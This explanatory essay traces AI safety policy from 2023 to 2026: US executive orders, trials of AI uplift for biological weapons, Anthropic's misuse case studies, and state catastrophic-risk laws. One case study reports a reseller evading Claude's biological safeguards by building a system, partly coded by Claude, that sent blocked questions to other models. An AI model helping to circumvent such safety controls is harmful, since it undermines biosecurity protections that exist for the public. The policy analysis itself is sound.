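Because danger is hard to measure directly, the order set temporary reporting thresholds based on computing power. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Owners of computing clusters had to report any cluster in a single data centre that could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations per second and had fast enough internal connections. Running at its theoretical maximum, such a cluster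 would take about 12 days to reach the general threshold for models and about 17 minutes to reach the biological one.

Developers had to tell the government about:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected it from attack;
- who owned and held the model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model), and how they secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour, and the measures they had taken in response.

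The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's standards agency, had 270 days to write guidance for those tests. Until then, developers had to report test results on biological weapons, software flaws, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication, but only if they had run such tests. Cluster owners had to report the location and computing power of their clusters. The order also directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models.

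At the signing, Biden said that companies would have to "prove" their most powerful systems were safe before anyone could use them, and share independent test results (White House, *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order*, 2023). Section 4.2 required neither. It let the government see a company's own results, but set no standard for models to meet and gave officials no power to block a release. On the scale of government responses, it was binding reporting, two steps above a request for information and one step below a licence.

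The order's legal basis was the Defense Production Act. Biden compared his use of the Act to wartime mobilisation and the development of Covid vaccines. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, argued that he had overreached, because earlier presidents had used the Act for shortages of physical goods and not to regulate a technology. The order's wording had already partly addressed this objection by presenting a safety rule as a supply measure, with the aim of ensuring the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI" for national defence and critical infrastructure. Biden had no general AI safety statute to use, and he said that "we still need Congress to act".

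### Bletchley

Two days later a summit on AI safety opened at Bletchley Park in England. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there recognising that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm, whether deliberate or accidental. That language is closer to the extinction statement than anything Biden said at his signing ceremony, but the declaration did not require its signatories to do anything about the danger.

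The British government also set up an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. The testing was voluntary, since the institute depended on the companies' cooperation and could not stop a release. Boak and O'Brien (2023) reported in *Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development* that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hoped to make the country a hub for AI safety. That gave Britain another reason to act, one that did not depend on how serious it thought the danger was.

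### What OpenAI asked for and what it got

OpenAI's requests in 2023 were specific enough to compare with what governments did.

| OpenAI's request | Position at the end of 2023 |
|---|---|
| A US agency that grants and withdraws licences | No such agency |
| A threshold based on computing power | Adopted, but as a trigger for reports and not for licences |
| Safety tests that a model must pass before release | Companies report their results, with no pass mark |
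| Independent audits | Official guidance on testing in preparation, but no compulsory audits |
| An international authority that can inspect and restrict | A summit, a non-binding declaration and a British institute without enforcement powers |
| No heavy regulation of smaller models | Reports only on models and clusters above the thresholds |

OpenAI got almost all the exemptions it asked for, but only a much weaker form of the restrictions it proposed. The simpler of two possible explanations is that licensing needed a new law, which Congress did not pass, while Biden used an existing statute to order companies to report. The other is that OpenAI never seriously wanted the restrictions. Altman's testimony can't rule that out, because he risked nothing by asking for licensing if Congress was unlikely to require it.

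### Whether the warnings caused the order

The extinction statement could have influenced the order, since Biden signed it five months after the statement and his staff were still writing it in September. But the government was interested in AI before the statement. Vice President Kamala Harris said at the signing that the administration had begun work on its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles on matters such as discrimination and privacy, before generative AI attracted wide attention. The standards agency had published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in January 2023. Altman and other executives had also visited the White House in early May, before he testified. The administration began requiring developers to report only after the warnings.

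Few of the reasons officials gave for the order concerned extinction. Its opening section lists fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs, reduced competition and risks to national security. Biden's speech covered deepfakes, voice scams and teenagers' mental health as well as hacking and weapons. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told Boak and O'Brien that the president had seen fake images of himself and his dog and had heard AI clone voices from three seconds of audio. Reed added that Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI, and "saw plenty more to worry about". The White House chief of staff, Jeff Zients, recalled Biden telling his aides to move as fast as the technology. Biden believed the government had acted too late on social media, a point several senators had made to Altman in May.

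People could already see most of these harms. AI voice scams and fake images existed in 2023, and Marcus had told the senators about a chatbot that falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment. Nothing in the officials' accounts suggests that they needed to believe in a risk of extinction to support the order. Biden came closest to crediting the companies when he thanked the developers in the room "for educating us".

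ChatGPT explains the timing of the government's response better than the warnings do. Musk had been warning of catastrophe since 2014 and Altman since 2015, without any such response. Hawley told the Senate hearing in May that it could not have taken place a year earlier, because the technology had not yet "burst into public consciousness". Boak and O'Brien described the administration's strategy as a sign of the disruption that tools such as ChatGPT had already caused. They reported other pressures: labour and civil rights groups wanted the order to address present-day harms, and the European Union was close to finishing its own AI law after more than two years of work.

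The warnings as a whole probably shaped section 4.2 of the order, because its content is harder to explain without them. The president's alarm at fake photographs of his dog does not obviously explain why the order demands test results on whether a model can replicate itself, but fear of losing control of AI does. Altman had suggested that test to Kennedy. He had also proposed a computing threshold and mentioned biological agents, and Amodei gave the same subcommittee a more detailed warning about biological weapons in July. This does not prove that the ideas came from the companies. Hinton, Bengio and other researchers outside the companies had similar fears, and an independent group, the Alignment Research Center, had already tested whether GPT-4 could act autonomously.

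ChatGPT also gave the warnings more weight, because it made Altman famous enough for senators to want to hear him and its abilities made his warnings easier to believe. It seems most likely that the new products led the government to act in 2023 and that the warnings influenced a few of its demands. The warnings were clearly not enough by themselves, since Congress heard them firsthand and passed no comparable law.

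### The revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The revoking order was titled "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Federal policy turned further against regulation in December 2025, when a White House order directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

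The companies kept issuing warnings. Altman compared his work to the Manhattan Project in July 2025, and Amodei likened chip sales to arming North Korea. If warnings reliably sped up government intervention, policy should not have moved the other way while they continued. The obvious difference between October 2023 and January 2025 is the president. Trump cancelled the order within hours of his inauguration, too soon for new evidence about AI to have been the reason.

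These events fit a weaker version of the claim, that warnings may hasten or shape regulation under an administration that already wants to regulate but have little effect under one that does not. Someone who believes the stronger version could reply that Trump would have gone further without the warnings, but this can't be tested, because there is no version of his second term without them to compare. Trump did sign an order on advanced models in June 2026, and some of its tasks resemble those in Biden's order, according to the Congressional Research Service. By then the companies had been warning his administration for nearly seventeen months, so the warnings alone cannot explain why he acted when he did.

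## Warnings about biological weapons, and what trials and records show

Researchers can test at least part of what AI companies have claimed about biological weapons before any disaster happens, which is not possible for most warnings of catastrophe. They can set people a hard biological task, give half of them an AI model and compare the results. Several groups have done this since 2024.

### Amodei's forecast

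On 25 July 2023 Dario Amodei testified before the Senate subcommittee that had heard Altman in May. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, grouped the risks of AI by when they would occur. He said bias and misinformation were already present, while loss of control was too distant and abstract to make policy for directly. He asked the senators to concentrate on the risks "we will face in two to three years", above all those involving biology.

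Amodei wrote that some steps in using biology to cause harm require specialist knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could supply it. The models of 2023 could fill in some steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating from this, he saw a "substantial risk" that within two to three years, unless developers added guardrails, models would be able to fill in all of them, giving far more people the technical ability to carry out a large attack.

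This forecast is unusually complete, and the period it covers, July 2025 to July 2026, has now ended. Amodei forecast a capability, not an attack, so a year without an attack does not refute him. His forecast included a condition about guardrails, and every large developer now has some, but researchers can still check the forecast by testing models with the safeguards switched off.

The study behind the forecast is harder to judge because Amodei described it only in outline. There are good reasons not to publish such research, but outsiders could not check it. Amodei offered senators private briefings and said that the officials and researchers who had already heard the results found them "disquieting".

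Senators from both parties were alarmed, according to Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023). Amodei asked them for tighter security along the supply chain, from chip-making machines to finished models. He also wanted more money for research on testing AI, and safety tests that new models would have to pass before release. He conceded that such tests might slow AI development substantially, but said this might be necessary.

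### The first trials

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group could also use GPT-4. The participants answered questions about five stages of making and using a biological weapon. Specialists marked the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used AI.

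Participants with GPT-4 scored higher for accuracy than those without it, by 0.88 points among biologists and 0.25 points among students. Neither difference was statistically significant, and OpenAI acknowledged that a trial of this size could detect only very large effects. The biologists' larger gain is also hard to interpret because OpenAI gave them a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions.

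In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked 15 groups of three people to plan a whole attack. They compared groups that had a language model with groups that had only the internet. RAND, the policy research organisation that published the study, said the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack.

Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned against treating either study as conclusive. Both tested information and planning without having anyone do laboratory work. The studies are also old. OpenAI had released GPT-4 before Amodei testified, so neither study provides much evidence about the models he was forecasting.

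### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for four hours a day, five days a week. They worked without guidance on five tasks that together represent the work of making a virus.

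The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The developers' safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges, were off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce.

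The AI group did have a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have lowered the chance of success somewhat, or more than doubled it.

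Records of what the participants did help explain the small effect. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often made mistakes on a task that depended on exact genetic details. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. By the last week, the AI group thought the models were less helpful than it had in the second week, while the internet group had become more convinced that AI would have helped.

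Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the central tasks. So few participants completed them that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success with AI, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result is therefore decent evidence against a dramatic effect on novices, but it does little to rule out a moderate one.

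The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI developers, helped pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but it had no authority over the design. The researchers also registered their main measure before they started. It is unclear which result the developers would have preferred, since they both warn about this danger and sell the models.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes an earlier pilot that compared people using ChatGPT o1 and the internet with people using only the internet. The pilot had at most ten participants, too few for a statistically significant result.

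### Better results on a computer

AI helps novices far more when the work is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and computing tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were about 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts without AI had taken four of the eight sets of tasks, and the novices with AI outscored them on three of those four. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so that comparison may favor the novices.

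The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them, which suggests that the novices did not know how to use them well. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests combining biology with programming, also found that leading models working alone match or exceed human experts.

Zhang's novices and Hong's used models of roughly the same generation, so newer AI cannot explain why their results differ so much. A more likely explanation is that knowing what to do was only part of the difficulty. A beginner also has to handle equipment, keep samples clean, and notice when the AI is wrong. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, likewise suggests that uplift may be much larger for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work.

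Amodei's forecast therefore looks partly right. By mid-2026 AI could supply much of the specialist knowledge he had described in 2023, though nobody has shown publicly that it could supply all of it reliably. The laboratory trial is evidence against his further claim that many more people would gain the ability to carry out an attack, but it took place in the first weeks of his forecast period, with the models then available.

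### Later models and trained scientists

Hong and colleagues cautioned against using their result as an estimate of worst-case risk. Participants had access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last few weeks of the trial, and developers have since released several more capable generations. If newer models make fewer mistakes about exact details, that would remove one obstacle Hong's novices faced. The 2026 review cites a study in which current models could accurately guide a user through recreating a known live virus. Improved written advice may still not help beginners much with physical skills, which people seem to learn more easily from video.

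Trained scientists may gain more from AI's knowledge than beginners do, because they already have the physical skills and can recognise a wrong answer. But they also need less help, so they could gain less. The published laboratory trials of novices cannot show which is true.

In the system card, or technical document, that accompanies Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a trial in which biologists with doctorates wrote plans either with AI or with only the internet. Those with AI scored 0.64 and the others scored 0.37. No plan was fully viable. This is stronger evidence of uplift than anything from 2024, but it comes from the developer, and the trial did not test whether the biologists could carry out their plans.

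Some newer trials measure only whether releasing a model would add to the danger from models people can already use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, compares novices using its Beam model with novices using Kimi K3, an existing model, on a planning exercise. The Beam group scored lower, but the trial was small and the difference was not statistically significant. Beam could also have passed even if both models were dangerous. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models, which would be more informative.

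### Safeguards without proof of danger

In May 2025, before the laboratory results were available, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of safeguards than before, meant partly to stop people with basic technical training from making known weapons. The company said it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them. According to Zhang and colleagues, novices had done notably better with AI help in Anthropic's own trials, which contributed to the decision. They also noted that some earlier studies of this kind had only eight to ten participants.

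OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as having high capability in biology under its Preparedness Framework, but said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

Both steps were precautions, so whether they were justified depends on what the companies could have known at the time. Hong's participants used Claude Opus 4, among other models, with the classifiers off, so their trial is a partial check on Anthropic's decision. The trial showed no large benefit, but its results came after Opus 4's release. Even the largest trial of its kind did not rule out a moderate benefit, so Anthropic probably could not have settled the question in May 2025 by testing longer.

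If a trial with 153 people is too small to show that a model is safe, as this defence holds, it is hard to see what evidence would persuade a company to lift its precautions, especially as companies keep developing more capable models.

Anthropic's 2026 system cards distinguish between two thresholds. The first concerns help with known chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic treats its models as having reached it. The company's risk report lists the safeguards it applies as a result, which include real-time filters, later monitoring of conversations, limits on access and rewards for people who report weaknesses. The second threshold concerns novel weapons, and Anthropic says its models have not reached it. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 says that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but still places the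 model below the second threshold.

By September Anthropic was expressing more doubt. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says tests clearly showed that the company's 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that for its current models "the evidence is no longer certain". Anthropic therefore restricted a wide range of biological research questions on Claude Fable 5, including some with legitimate uses. The restrictions probably annoy paying scientists, so the company's worry seems sincere.

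Outside studies such as Zhang's have largely confirmed the companies' claims about AI's biological knowledge. Outsiders have tested the claim about novices in the laboratory only once at a useful scale, and the result neither confirmed nor refuted it. Anthropic's judgement about novel weapons and its trial with expert biologists still rest mainly on the company's own tests and choice of threshold.

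### What Anthropic found on its own platform

Anthropic's September report also contains five case studies of biological research on its platform. The company says that, to its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before.

The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilian scientists, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a reseller that served dozens of researchers in countries where Claude is not available. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the reseller's operator returned within days and then built a system that sent sensitive questions to other companies' models. Claude wrote much of the code for that system.

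In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on bird flu. Safeguards on Anthropic's stronger models restricted the researcher to two of its weakest models for this work, and the company judged that the help they gave was limited and mostly clerical.

Claude gave more help in the other three cases. One customer of another reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on a family of viruses in about an hour. The classifiers did not block it, because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Two other researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, largely for medical purposes, with little interference. Anthropic says this was by design, because its classifiers are meant to keep novices from making known weapons and cannot reliably detect an expert's intent.

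Anthropic described the people involved as working scientists and did not say that they intended harm, but some news reports made the cases sound more like foiled attacks. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* referred to "several potential plots", though it also explained that Anthropic could not tell whether the research was legitimate. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* opened by saying that Anthropic had "blocked" the scientists, but the company's safeguards had let much of the work through before it banned the accounts. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* attributed the activity to "bad actors".

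None of the five cases is a documented attack, and none is clearly an attempt to make a weapon. Anthropic reported no release of a pathogen and no injuries. It said the cases were evidence that researchers linked to certain states want access to American AI for work that could be misused, but not that AI-assisted biological threats were imminent. A search of 30 days of activity connected with such states' institutions found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

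The cases support part of Anthropic's warning, because they show people going to some trouble to get round its controls for sensitive biological work. The cases do not show that its safeguards prevented an attack. The first researchers' work continued after the block, and nobody knows what any of them would have done with unrestricted help. A company can see only what happens on its own systems, so its records cannot rule out misuse of other models.

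Anthropic concludes from the toxin cases that advanced biological capabilities can be offered safely only to approved users. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the intelligence age* likewise makes trusted access for defenders the first of its five pillars. Requiring approval is reasonable because it is hard to judge a user's intentions from a conversation, but it also leaves the companies to decide which scientists get the best tools.

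### Government measures that cite the risk

Both the Biden and Trump administrations cited biological risk in their AI policies. Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued three months after Amodei testified, named biological weapons among its reasons for requiring reports. In July 2025 the Trump White House warned in America's AI Action Plan that AI could help malicious people make dangerous pathogens. It proposed that institutions with federal research funding buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. It also proposed that the government evaluate AI models in partnership with their developers.

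Both documents came after the warning and named the danger, but neither cited a company's statement as its reason. The concern also had other sources. Amodei noted that Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, had raised similar worries with the Senate in March 2023. Trump's May 2025 order on dangerous laboratory research had also required a revision of the federal rules on screening synthetic DNA.

The content of the 2025 plan also fits those other sources better. Amodei had asked for AI models to be required to pass safety tests. The plan's most concrete biological requirement applied to laboratories and the companies that sell them DNA, where biosecurity specialists had long wanted controls. If AI companies' warnings had been the main cause, more of the burden would probably have fallen on AI models.

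Three years after the warnings, Congress had still not made the tests that Amodei wanted compulsory. But the warnings may have contributed to later policies by giving officials who already worried about pathogens a reason to worry about AI too.

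## State laws on catastrophic risk and the charge of regulatory capture

Congress has never required AI developers to test their models, but some state legislatures have passed laws on catastrophic risk from AI. California, New York and Illinois now define "catastrophic risk" by the number of victims and the dollar value of damage. Some companies that had warned of catastrophe lobbied against such laws. In October 2025, a White House official accused Anthropic, which had supported one such law, of using fear to get rules that suited it.

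### California's vetoed bill

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. The bill's term for catastrophe was "critical harm". According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), this included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The definition set no minimum number for "mass" casualties.

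Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. The bill would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year. The ban on unreasonable risk went well beyond the reporting that Biden's 2023 order required, though developers would not have needed official permission to release a model.

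Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that it would slow progress and that the federal government should regulate AI instead. Legislators had already dropped plans to create a new agency and to let the attorney general sue before any harm occurred, after which some companies softened their criticism, according to Digitpatrox's *California governor vetoes major AI safety bill*. More than 125 entertainers signed a letter supporting the bill, and a trade group opposing it released an AI-generated rock song, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

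Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous (GZERO Media, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill*).

### The laws that passed

Wiener returned with SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later. It replaced the ban on unreasonable risk with duties to publish and report.

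| Law | Harm it covers | Who has the heaviest duties | Compulsory independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Mass casualties, or $500 million in damage | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Every year |
| SB 53, California (2025) | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | None |
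| RAISE Act, New York (as amended in 2026) | Same definition as SB 53 | Same threshold as SB 53 | None |
| SB 315, Illinois (2026) | Virtually the same definition | Same threshold as SB 53 | Every year, from 2028 |

Under SB 53, the harm must come from a single incident in which a frontier model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows that the law excludes risks from information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form, which in effect makes uplift part of the legal definition.

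SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly tell the state about risks from models they use internally. Any developer of a frontier model has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also forbids these developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their own models. That clause isn't limited to statements that play down the danger, so an exaggerated warning could also break the law, unless the company made it in good faith and had reasonable grounds.

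Anthropic was the only major AI company to back the bill publicly, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025). Meta called the law "a positive step" in a statement to KQED (*Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*). Legislators removed a requirement for yearly audits that was in an earlier version.

New York enacted the RAISE Act in December 2025. It originally covered harms of at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and required developers to report incidents within 72 hours, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Amendments in 2026 brought it closer to California's law. A first violation can now cost a developer at most $1 million, down from $10 million, and a later one $3 million, down from $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's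 *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $3 million is about 0.6% of a year's revenue. New York also initially passed an audit requirement, but it was removed after months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence", according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

Illinois kept the audits in SB 315, which the state House passed unanimously and Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Auditors must say whether a developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary of their findings. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the law, while other technology companies lobbied hard against it.

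California returned to auditing on 9 September, when Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 sets up a voluntary system in which approved organisations assess AI models. Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* described a new standards commission, but according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, an existing state agency is in charge. SB 813 is broader than SB 53, and its July draft set no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive.

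OpenAI and Anthropic supported both bills. TechNet, a technology trade association, opposed SB 813, arguing that companies could face conflicting standards in different states. In a letter about AB 1405, it and other business groups called the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026).

The companies' warnings probably influenced the content of these laws more than their timing. SB 53's findings list hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, the dangers the companies had stressed. But the findings credit a report Newsom had commissioned and testimony to the legislature, and academics and safety groups had raised the same dangers. When SB 813 became law, its author, Jerry McNerney, said people had learned "just this week" that AI posed real threats to humanity. The Senate had already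 passed a version of the bill 31 to 7, so that week's warnings may have helped get it signed but cannot be why he wrote it.

### What the companies warned of and lobbied for

OpenAI's position has changed the most. In 2023 Sam Altman asked Congress for an agency that could grant and withdraw licences, and the next year his company opposed a California bill that required no licence. Kwon's preference for federal rules could reconcile those positions, but it can't explain Altman's Senate testimony in May 2025. When Senator Ted Cruz asked how a European-style system of prior approval would affect the race with China, Altman said it would be "disastrous". He had wanted licences for models much more powerful than those of 2023, so by his own reasoning the case for them should have grown stronger by 2025.

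In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, wrote that AI capabilities had reached "a new chapter" and that policy needed one too. MLex (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had given a similar reason for supporting Illinois's law. More capable models are a good reason for stricter rules, and OpenAI's support for compulsory audits suggests it was willing to bear some of the cost. But OpenAI also wanted a single national standard, which would be easier for it to follow than many state laws.

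Anthropic has been more consistent, though it has not always asked for strong rules immediately. Dario Amodei wanted compulsory safety tests in 2023, but in March 2024 Anthropic said it was not yet obvious what standards a testing regime should use. It gave SB 1047 cautious support only after the bill was amended. In June 2026 Amodei proposed rules closer to aviation regulation, with compulsory outside tests for cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He said the release of a model that failed should be "blocked or reversed".

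Among the other companies, Google opposed SB 1047 even though Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, had signed the extinction statement the year before. These positions are in tension but don't contradict each other. Meta also opposed the bill, which was consistent with the views of its leaders, who had not signed the statement. Musk supported the bill, which was consistent with his warnings since 2014. His company xAI later sued over Colorado's AI law, but that law was not about catastrophe.

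### Sacks's charge and Anthropic's reply

In October 2025 Anthropic's Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of AI. David Sacks, a technology investor and then the White House's lead AI adviser, replied on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups.

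Amodei answered a week later. He pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and argued that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because they were among its most important customers. He also said Anthropic would prefer a national standard to separate state laws.

Regulatory capture means an industry, or some firms in it, shaping rules for their own benefit. The state laws mostly impose costs on Anthropic that start-ups avoid. If Anthropic were using the laws to hold back start-ups, they should do the reverse, imposing costs on start-ups that Anthropic avoids or can easily afford. A company that builds products on someone else's model, or trains a small one, has no duties under SB 53. A company that trains a frontier model but earns less than $500 million must still publish basic information and report incidents, so Amodei's word "exempt"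 was slightly too strong. Anthropic has all the heavier duties. In New York, large developers also pay for the office that supervises them, according to *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

Amendments to the RAISE Act made it even less likely to cover start-ups. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original law covered companies that spent more than $5 million on one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. A well-funded start-up with no sales could have met that test, but it would fall below the revenue threshold that replaced it. This is good for competition but may be bad for safety, since a model's danger does not depend on its developer's income. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future.

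Anthropic could still gain an advantage over medium-sized competitors. If an audit and the staff to prepare for it cost $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.01% for one earning $50 billion. SB 53 also required safety plans that the leading developers already published voluntarily, so the law cost them less than it cost large competitors that had disclosed less. Anthropic may have found SB 53 easy to support for that reason.

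Amodei's 2026 proposal would create a more serious barrier because it would apply above a threshold of computing power. Even a new company with no revenue would have to pass the tests before it could compete with Anthropic's best models. Anthropic would have to pass them too, and the government could block its products. How much the tests favoured Anthropic would depend on whether newcomers could afford them and find a qualified tester.

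The best evidence that the industry shaped these laws for its own benefit comes from attempts to weaken them. New York cut its penalties by 90% and dropped audits, and California removed audits from SB 53. Sacks's account does not explain why Anthropic then supported audits in Illinois. He also exaggerated the company's responsibility for state regulation, much of which concerns discrimination, deepfakes and privacy. Companies may have other reasons to exaggerate danger, such as selling shares, and comparing who pays to comply would not reveal them. Compliance costs alone are evidence against the claim that Anthropic used these laws to damage start-ups, but they are consistent with the milder claim that it helped choose rules it could afford.

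### The order against state laws

Sacks's accusation came during a federal campaign to override state AI laws. The Senate had already rejected a broad override by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). On 11 December 2025, President Trump pursued the same goal through Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband funds.

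An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The administration must persuade a court that federal law or the Constitution overrides it, or persuade Congress to pass a statute. In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), EPIC's president, Alan Butler, argued that Trump had no authority to eliminate state laws. Illinois still enacted SB 315 nearly seven months after the order. But Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

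Sacks's main argument for an override was that 50 sets of state rules would "jeopardize America's lead in the AI race", as he wrote in March 2026 (Associated Press, *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*, 2026). The argument about conflicting rules is reasonable for AI law as a whole but weak for the three catastrophe laws, because they use nearly the same definition and thresholds. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) called them "essentially a national framework".

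A broader argument is that any safety rule slows American developers while Chinese ones carry on. It has some force against SB 1047, which could have kept a model off the market, and against Amodei's proposal, which could do the same. But the laws that passed let a company release a model without anyone's approval, and publishing a safety plan is unlikely to delay it much. Anyone who thinks these laws endanger America's lead should be able to point to a delay they have caused. There is little evidence yet either way, because most of the duties in New York's and Illinois's laws do not begin until 2027.

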